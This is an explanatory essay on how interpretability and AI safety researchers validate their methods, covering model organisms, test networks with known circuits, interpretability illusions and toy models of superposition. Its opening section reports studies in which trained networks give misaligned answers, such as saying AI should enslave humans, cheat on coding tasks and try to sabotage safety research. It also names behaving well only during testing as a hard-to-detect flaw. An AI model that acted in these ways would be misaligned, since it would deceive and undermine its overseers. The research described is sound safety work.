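A model organism is a species that biologists study in place of others. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that safety researchers make their own model organisms by training networks to have a particular flaw. The researchers then know what the flaw is and how it arose, so they can check whether a method for finding or removing it works. They can also compare the network before and after this training.

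Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a network on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in general. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans.

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in much smaller networks, the smallest with half a billion weights, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The networks gave misaligned answers on other subjects but still wrote coherently, which earlier small versions had often failed to do. This makes them better stand-ins for networks that give fluent bad advice.

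*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such organisms with 168 questions outside the subjects they were trained on. Each network answered every question eight times. The medical network gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial one 34.5 per cent and the sports one 27.3 per cent.

The researchers also used pairs of ready-made answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how far training had shifted each network's preference towards the misaligned answer. On ten pairs kept for validation, the average shifts were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 on a logarithmic scale, and each network shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of the ten. The agreement is striking, but ten pairs are very few, and the medical network produced all the answers.

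Similar behaviour does not show that the three networks share a mechanism. To find out, researchers have to identify the parts that cause the flaw in one network, then see whether changing the corresponding parts of the others removes it. Even a positive result would leave external validity open. All three networks acquired their flaw from a concentrated dose of bad advice, so agreement among them, like agreement among several dumb holes, shows only that the effect is robust within one family of stand-ins.

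A 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues gives a specific reason to worry about that concentrated dose. They ran networks on random text before and after narrow training and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Although the text was unrelated to the training, the difference on the first few words revealed what the training had been about. When they added this difference to the network's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the training data. An AI agent given these results was much better at identifying the subject of the training than agents that could only question the network.

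Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to a small, uniform set of examples. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. A method that finds hidden flaws in these organisms may therefore be detecting the narrowness of the training. If so, it could fail on a network that learned the same flaw from a few examples scattered through a large, varied collection.

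In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training. They rewarded a network for solving coding tasks that the company had used to train its own products, choosing tasks on which it could cheat. The network learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways, and even tried to sabotage safety research. This is better evidence that emergent misalignment can arise without a specially written set of bad examples. The case is not quite natural, though, because the researchers had first told the network about ways to cheat.

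### Checking the target

Repeating an experiment on the stand-in cannot show that the target works in the same way, so scientists need evidence from the target itself. For dumb holes, that evidence could come from a small black hole left over from the early universe, which would be hotter than a large one, making its radiation easier to detect. Scientists have used the Fermi space telescope to search for traces of such objects. For mice, the evidence comes from patients, and researchers have to collect it separately for each disease.

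Interpretability researchers can get this evidence more easily when a network has acquired a flaw during ordinary training. They can find the activations that produce a similar flaw in a model organism, predict what suppressing the same pattern will do in the ordinary network, and test the prediction. They would also need to suppress other patterns of equal size for comparison, because almost any large disturbance changes what a network does. If the flaw disappears only when they suppress the predicted pattern, and the network's other abilities survive, that is good evidence of a shared mechanism. If the prediction fails, the organism may still be useful for studying its own flaw, as a condensate is for studying sound.

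This test requires a network that researchers already know to be flawed. Some of the flaws that worry them most, such as behaving well only during testing, would be hard to recognise. Until researchers find a clear natural case, they can study the stand-in in detail but cannot compare it with the thing it stands for, much like the physicists with their condensates.

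## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers who explain a brain or a language model have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. They can, however, test their method on a system that engineers designed and compare the result with the design. If the method gives a false account of that system, they have less reason to trust it elsewhere. The deliberately flawed networks used in AI safety research allow only part of this check, because their makers know what the flaw is but not which parts of the network produce it. For a microchip or a compiled program, engineers also know what the parts do.

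### Brain science on a games chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already photographed the chip's circuits and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the whole chip and record the activity of every transistor. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three kinds of behaviour.

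Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, does a small operation such as adding two numbers, stores the result and repeats. The numbers sit in small storage locations called registers, one of which, the accumulator, holds results. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of the methods would lead to this description.

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
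|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors into types by their wiring | Several types in regular patterns | There is only one physical type |
| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the last pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | None of the five published examples deals directly with brightness |
| Correlate pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations | Larger groups are strongly coordinated |
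| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | The registers affect the accumulator, but in *Pitfall* not the reverse | Each affects the other |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Correct, but this says little about how the chip computes |

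Many of these results look like published findings about brains, and some are true. But nobody could work out from them that the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording also damaged the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists do with brain tissue. They forced a transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while damaging any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 were each necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one.

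Some of those 186 transistors are needed to start *Donkey Kong*, but their function has nothing to do with the game. They belong to simple circuits, such as those that add numbers. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a digit in addition, and only *Donkey Kong* happens to need that carry before its first picture. Damaging the transistor stops that game and spares the other two, but it would also stop any fourth game that needed the same carry. The experiment correctly identifies a cause, but calling these "*Donkey Kong* transistors", as a neuroscientist might, adds a false claim about what they do.

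### How far the comparison goes

Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own experiment. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution produced the brain while a small team designed the chip. The experiment was also crude. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so it covered only the first ten seconds of each. The failure comes partly from the choice of tasks, because damage to the transistors would have been much easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

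Another difference is that the chip can run any program. What makes *Donkey Kong* different from *Pitfall* is in the game's code, outside the processor, so nobody should expect to find it in the transistors. An animal's skills depend at least partly on connections that learning has changed, and a trained network's skills are in its weights. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a neuron that serves one task than a transistor that serves one game.

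Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. The chip is small, it does exactly the same thing every time, and they could record and damage any part of it. Because they had all the data there was, their study is a strong argument against the belief that more data will be enough. It is weaker evidence against any particular method, because a method may suit brains better than chips.

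### Networks compiled from programs

Interpretability researchers wanted test systems more like the networks they study. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without any training. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and the compiler builds a part of the network for each instruction.

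One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. A researcher who applies an interpretability method to this network can check whether the method finds those two parts and their order.

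Compiled networks are unusually tidy because the compiler reserves separate directions for each quantity in the program. Lindner and colleagues concede that these networks are not necessarily realistic. *InterpBench* (2024) tried to fix this with 85 networks that researchers trained to follow compiled programs, and one more that follows a simplified version of a circuit from GPT-2. During training, the researchers copied an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and trained the network to respond as the program would. The finished networks have weights more like those of ordinary networks, but their circuits are still known.

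Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tested circuit-finding methods on 16 such networks. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own method learns from networks with known circuits and then predicts the circuits of new ones. Its median score was 0.946, and a method they adapted from another field reached 0.950. Without information about how connections meet, their own method's median fell to 0.926. They had shown mathematically that the effect of changing one connection can depend on another that feeds the same part of the network, but they don't claim that such interactions explain the drop.

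A method can score 0.95 even when most of the connections it picks are outside the circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and 20 of them form the circuit. A method with that score might pick out 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980. Only about 16 per cent of the connections it picked would belong to the circuit.

### Easier and stranger than trained networks

High scores on these networks don't show that a method will work on a language model, because the test networks are smaller and follow short programs that a person wrote. They may also be the easiest ones to build. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 new cases to the benchmark, but kept only the eight in which the trained network reproduced its program well enough.

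The test networks are also unusually favorable to the methods, because their training, unlike ordinary training, discourages parts outside the circuit from affecting the answer. A method that relies on removing parts could therefore do well on the benchmark but give wrong results on a language model, where self-repair can hide a part's effect.

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so benchmarks on real networks need another way to judge circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five language models, scoring circuits of various sizes by how well they preserved the network's behaviour. The best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a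 competition on the same benchmark later that year improved their results by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose contributions were unstable.

To test whether a circuit works alone, researchers have to replace everything outside it with zeros, average values or values from another input. The resulting score depends on this choice as well as on the circuit. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, the choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) raises a related concern, that the score may favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. It tests this with InterpBench networks, where researchers know which circuit is right.

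Another substitute is to check a fast method against a slow one. The slow method, activation patching, swaps an activation for its value on another input and measures how much the output changes. The fast method, attribution patching, estimates this change by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the output. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes along a straight line. If the output is *x*² and the swap raises *x* from 1 to 3, the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 4, but the real change is 8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature. On a GPT-2 task that involves choosing a larger number, the fast method found 70.1 per cent of the five attention heads that the slow method ranked highest, and the corrected version found 83.2 per cent. These figures measure only agreement with activation patching, which ablates one part at a time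 and so, like any ablation, can be misled by backups.

### One network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a perfect score would single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, the rule by which two switches control one staircase light. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, so it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit instead of searching for a good one.

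There are several ways to build exclusive-or from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one of two switches is up and that they are not both up. Another is to check whether only the first is up or only the second is. Both methods always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When both switches are up, the first method's checks give "yes, at least one" and "yes, both", while both of the second method's checks give "no".

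Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that compute exclusive-or correctly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. One unit can have two meanings. Suppose, for example, that a unit adds its inputs, giving 0 when both switches are down, 1 when one is up and 2 when both are. If we count anything above 0.5 as "yes", then "yes" means that at least one switch is up, but if we count only values above 1.5, it means that both are.

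Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. This test is stricter because it involves interventions. In the first method, for example, when only one switch is up, the "both up" step gives no and the light is on. Changing that step to yes turns the light off. An algorithm passes if changing the matching activations in the network always has the same effect on the output as changing the step. The researchers tried only two algorithms, and both passed, fitting the same network in a total of 159 different ways.

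As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, since some of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Exclusive-or is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four combinations of inputs. When a network had to learn several logical rules at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four rules. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They admit that language models may not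 have this problem, but think that anyone who believes this should show why the problem goes away.

An engineer who only wants to predict or control the network could use any explanation that passes the tests. That is reasonable for exclusive-or, where every input has been tested. But a language model constantly receives text that nobody tried during the analysis, and two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the new text.

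### Simplified copies on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original. They put the simplified activations back into a copy of the network and checked its output against the original's on new kinds of input.

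Their main example was a two-layer transformer that learned to close brackets correctly. A "{", for instance, has to be closed by a "}". The network trained on 200,000 sequences, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. It then closed brackets perfectly in familiar arrangements and almost perfectly in new ones. In sequences nested more deeply than any it had trained on, it was right about 75 per cent of the time.

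The network's method resembles one that a person might program. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is. The attention head in the second layer then uses this depth to find the most recent opening bracket that still needs closing. It does so by comparing a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified these queries and keys in two ways, using a sample of 1,000 training sequences:

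- They reduced the vectors from 32 dimensions to a few, keeping the directions with the most variation.
- They sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.

On familiar arrangements, a copy with only four dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original still succeeded almost every time, but the copy's predictions often differed. Testing only familiar arrangements would therefore have led to the mistaken conclusion that four dimensions explain the attention head. The clustered copies also closely matched the original on familiar arrangements but often differed from it on new ones.

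The errors suggest that the copies kept coarse information about a bracket's depth but lost some of the finer information that separates, say, depth 4 from depth 6. The most prominent directions show whether the depth is odd or even, and the copies tended to choose a bracket an even number of places away from the right one. In deeper sequences, a copy with eight dimensions did badly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original did well. The network may need directions that hardly vary in the training data to handle unfamiliar cases.

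A third simplification would have led a researcher to overestimate the network, whereas the others would have led to an underestimate. The original gives most of its attention to one bracket and spreads the rest over others. Friedman and colleagues made a copy that gives all its attention to the top choice. This copy matched the original on every test except the deeper sequences, where it did slightly better. The original sometimes made mistakes there because it gave some attention to other brackets, even though its top choice was right.

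Friedman and colleagues also tested larger networks that complete computer code and had been trained on Java functions. Copies with fewer dimensions matched these networks better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest where the network had to be exact, such as when closing a bracket or repeating an earlier word. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to help copy earlier text, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

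The gap isn't universal. In another test, on networks that translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified copies handled a familiar verb in new combinations as well as they handled the training examples, and did slightly worse on longer sequences. All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They think simplifying a whole circuit might widen the gap. Including unusual inputs in the sample used for simplification would probably help, but only if researchers can guess which ones matter.

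Friedman and colleagues point to a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers long studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. They discovered cells that respond when an object moves differently from its background only when they used more natural scenes.

### Patterns along random directions

A known answer can also be that there is nothing to find. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested a common way of interpreting a neuron, which is to look at the sentences that activate it most and see what they share. BERT is an older language model, and its final layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers. For neuron 221 in that layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia articles began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out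 of bags and pockets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with randomly chosen directions, which nobody would expect to be meaningful. Two people read ten sentences at a time without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or direction, or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
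| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real, since people rarely agreed on one in random sentences. But random directions produced patterns just as well, so finding one was no evidence that a neuron was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens mainly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be similar neighbours. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the collection.

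Some directions did have a more general meaning. Certain words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in more than one collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several collections, which would have ruled out the song-title interpretation.

Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, have a similar problem. They rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept those directions close to their random starting points. The resulting autoencoders scored nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

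## Experiments on toy neural networks: the case of superposition

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they suspect that language models store features in superposition, which means representing more features than the model has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Much of the case for this idea comes from a toy model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on invented data and found that the networks store features this way when the features are rare.

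Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to interpret. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help store more than one.

### The set-up

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is absent most of the time, when its number is 0, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into a hidden layer of only *m* numbers, and the network then tries to recover the list:

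*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for one feature. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ, which is *W* with its rows and columns exchanged, measures how far *h* points along each of these directions. The bias *b* adds a constant to each output, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the average of

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

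where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* costs.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, it represented the two most important features in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were present.

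### Two features in one dimension

A smaller case shows why rarity matters. Suppose a network has two equally important input features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and its hidden layer is a single number. The network can store the features in opposite directions, as *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With no bias, the outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

| Features present | *h* | Outputs | Squared error | Probability |
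|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − *p*)² |
| Only the first | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Only the second | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | *p*² |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are present and cancel out, so the loss is 2*p*². Alternatively, it can store the first feature exactly and always give the same guess for the second. The best guess is the second feature's average, *p*, and the loss is then its variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing the dimension is better when 2*p*² is less than *p*(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is below 1/3. If each feature appears 10 per cent of the time, the loss is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 with storing only one. At 40 per cent, the losses are 0.32 and 0.24.

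Sharing works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the output for the second feature would be −1 whenever the first appeared alone. Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature. The total loss with that readout is *p*(1 − *p*), so sharing is no better than dropping a feature.

The threshold of 1/3 depends on the details of the model. If errors in the second feature count a tenth as much, sharing wins only when *p* is below 1/12. If we give the shared arrangement the best bias and adjust its weights to match, it wins for every *p* below 1/2. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a feature that is present can take any value from 0 to 1. With such features and no bias in the shared arrangement, sharing wins when *p* is below 4/7. In every version, sharing wins once the features are rare enough, and the toy model supports this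 general claim much better than it supports any particular threshold.

### Sudden changes

If sharing and dropping are the only choices, the best arrangement changes abruptly at *p* = 1/3, where both losses are 2/9. As *p* falls below 1/3, the weight of the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and boiling water is a familiar example. A magnet's magnetisation, by contrast, shrinks smoothly to zero as the magnet approaches its critical temperature.

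To see whether trained networks also jump, Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the two features were and how important the second one was. They trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The results had fairly sharp boundaries between networks that represented only the first feature, those that represented both in the same dimension and those that represented only the second.

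Their calculation compared only these three arrangements and missed a fourth, even though the model has only two weights to choose. According to Shi and colleagues, the researcher Tom McGrath found it when he worked out the exact loss in a comment published with the paper. When both features are important and usually present, their directions can coincide, and the network then outputs roughly their average for both. If both are always present, with values between 0 and 1 and no bias, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature.

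### Pentagons and other shapes

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. They calculated what share of a dimension each feature had:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has *D* = 1. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each feature's dot product is 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the other two. The sum of squares is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(−0.81)², or about 2.5, so *D* is 2/5.

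The shares could have taken any value up to 1, but they clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble the solutions to the old physics problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. In the network, spreading the directions out reduces interference. When one feature of the pentagon is present at full strength, the ReLU removes the two readings of −0.81. A slight negative bias reduces the two readings of 0.31, and longer feature vectors offset the bias's effect on the correct output. A wide layer can hold many such shapes at right angles to one another, so a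 feature interferes only with the others in its own shape.

The shapes distort and then give way to different ones when the features are not all alike. In one pentagon, each feature was present 5 per cent of the time, and making one feature rarer drew the others towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training often got stuck in a worse shape, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best result. With only one run, they might have seen a shape that was due to the starting weights.

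Elhage and colleagues remarked that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and that some of it was probably specific to their toy model. Later work by Shi and colleagues supports this caution. They describe a similar model with a different loss function, which favours one large block of overlapping features over many small shapes, and other models in which related features form clusters or rings.

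### What the toy assumes

The experimenters know all the features because they invented them, and each feature is a single number with a single direction. The features appear independently of one another. The network's only task is to copy its input, and it has to read each feature back along the same direction used to store it. None of this is guaranteed in a language model, whose features nobody can list beforehand.

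Elhage and colleagues relaxed the assumption of independence themselves. When two features always appeared together, the network put them at right angles if it had room and side by side if it had less. With even less room, it merged them into one direction and could no longer distinguish them. Features that never appeared together took opposite directions, since they could not cancel each other out. A larger network had ten dimensions for two bundles of ten related features each, and the features within each bundle were almost at right angles. If language models do the same, a researcher who studies a single topic might see little superposition even if the network has a lot of it.

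Neurons can respond to several features for other reasons. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features, and training did not separate them. The toy model of superposition therefore gives a how-possibly explanation of mixed neurons. Like Schelling's grid, it is an autonomous toy model, not based on an established theory.

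### From a few features to ten thousand

Theorists have made more progress on what happens when the toy network gets larger. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of 50 present at a time. Narrow networks gave some features vectors of ordinary length and others vectors of almost zero length, even though the features were statistically identical. As the hidden layer widened, the networks stored more of the features, and above a critical width they stored them all. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

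This transition is continuous because the fraction of stored features rises smoothly to 1. The two-feature toy could not have shown this because it has only one extra feature to store or drop. With thousands of features, the fraction can change gradually even if each feature is still either stored or dropped.

Guo and colleagues explain the critical width by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from storing it. The first is the same however wide the layer is. The second comes from interference, which decreases as the layer gets wider, so above the critical width the network does better to store every feature. If *E* of the *n* features are present on average, the critical width grows as *E* ln(*n*/*E*). For 50 features out of 10,000 this comes to about 265, which the theory multiplies by a constant that depends on how much the strengths of the features vary.

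Well below the critical width, the loss rises in proportion to the number of features present and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, doubling the width halves the loss, and raising the number of features present from 50 to 100 multiplies the loss by about 3.5. If some features are more common than others, the network tends to store the common ones first and needs a wider layer to store all the features.

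Guo and colleagues calculated this by treating the interference on each feature as random noise, a kind of mean-field approximation. Such approximations fail for a chain of spins, but this one closely matched the trained networks. It slightly overestimated the loss above the critical width. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, finds a similar width for reading features from random directions. About *k* log *n* dimensions are enough for a typical input with *k* features present, while a guarantee for every possible input needs roughly *k*². These results greatly improve our understanding of the storage toy, but they still assume independent features and a copying task.

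### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Useful networks must do more than copy their input, so researchers also want to know whether neurons can share computation. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that they can, by designing networks that compute many logical ANDs with fewer neurons than outputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a design that can handle any list of 10,000 ANDs needs about 100 neurons. The proof does not show that training would find such a design, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the computation in earlier toy models was largely trivial.

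Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, gave a toy network a harder task. They were testing a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, and they wanted test cases whose mechanisms they already knew. One of their networks had 100 inputs, which were usually zero and otherwise lay between −1 and 1, and it had to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each input *x*. A residual connection supplied the *x* term by carrying the inputs straight to the output, so a layer of 50 neurons had to compute only the 100 ReLU functions.

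The obvious solution is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is present, it is negative half the time, and the correct ReLU output is then zero. When it is positive, its square averages 1/3. The average loss from ignoring it is therefore 1/6, and since the network ignores half the inputs, the overall loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, per input.

The trained network did better than this. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons, though they suspected that this "compressed computation" might differ from computation in superposition. A few months later, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used the same network to test an improved method. They explained the network's low loss the same way, so they expected the method to find a separate component in the neurons' input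 weights for each of the 100 functions.

### An unintended term in the task

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the residual connection. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and read the outputs along the same directions. Random directions in such a space are almost at right angles, but they typically overlap by about 0.03. Suppose the directions for inputs 7 and 12 overlap by 0.03. If input 7 is 1 and input 12 is absent, the residual connection delivers 0.03 to output 12, where the right answer is zero. The neurons can reduce the loss by subtracting 0.03 from that output.

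The neurons therefore had a different task from the one the researchers intended. If *W*ₑ is the matrix of random directions, the residual connection supplies *W*ₑᵀ*W*ₑ*x* instead of *x*. Writing *M* for the difference between the identity matrix and *W*ₑᵀ*W*ₑ, the neurons have to supply

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

The second term mixes each input into the other outputs. It is linear, so it is unrelated to computing ReLU functions. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain layer of 50 neurons on this target, which reproduced the original results and let them vary *M* freely.

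When they set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on rare inputs. But the mixing might only have helped training find a shared solution that would also work without it. To check, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on the clean target. Its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution.

They also replaced *M* with random numbers and varied their typical size from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as this size grew to about 0.03 and then rose again. The trained network's neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which the mixing term enlarges the target and neglected those in which the term shrinks the target. That may be how the mixing lowered the loss, since the neglected parts of the target were smaller.

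This is strong evidence that the advantage came from the mixing, but the mixing does not fully explain the network. When Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from *M* alone, the result beat the obvious solution but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

The network had a single layer of 50 neurons, and its makers could inspect every weight, but they still misread it. They had compared its loss with that of one simple solution, calculated for a slightly different task. Observing the network's behaviour would not have corrected them, because it matched what they would expect if inputs shared neurons. In the reproduction by Bhagat and colleagues, the network treated all 100 inputs alike, and several neurons together brought each output to about 70 per cent of its correct value. Someone found the mistake by working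 out what the neurons had to produce and removing only the unintended term.

The mistake also affects the tests for which Braun and colleagues built the toy. They counted it as one of three toy models with known mechanisms, but they had trained the network rather than designed it, and had inferred how it worked. If they were wrong, a method that found 100 separate functions in the weights may have scored well for matching their inference. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the paper, says in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that he has not decided whether even a network that someone designed has one true explanation, or only explanations that are shorter and simpler than others.

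### Sharing under a different loss

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both the original paper and the correction, then helped find a version in which the neurons seem to share computation. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(*x*). With squared error, training still produced the obvious solution. They then trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily.

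Suppose, for example, that a network can either get 50 outputs exactly right and the other 50 wrong by 0.5, or get all 100 wrong by 0.4. The squared errors add up to 12.5 for the first choice and 16 for the second, so ignoring half the inputs gives the lower total. With fourth powers instead, the totals are about 3.1 and 2.6, so sharing is better.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the errors across the 100 inputs by the average error. For squared error, this ratio was 0.999, and half the inputs had almost all the error. For every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046 and hardly varied across ten training runs.

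Errors spread evenly across the inputs would not be convincing on their own, since the earlier network also treated its inputs alike. But this target had no mixing term that the network could use, and the obvious solution had 28 times the trained network's loss. A slightly better solution without sharing, which adds a constant to the ignored outputs, still had 26 times the loss.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Suppose one input uses neurons 1 to 5 and another uses neurons 5 to 9. When only the first input is present, all five of its neurons are active, but only one of the second input's neurons is. A readout that averages each set therefore gives 1 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. The network's readout is close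 to a pseudoinverse, the linear map that comes nearest to undoing the input weights. The readout also makes every output somewhat too small, which reduces the leakage into the many outputs that should be zero.

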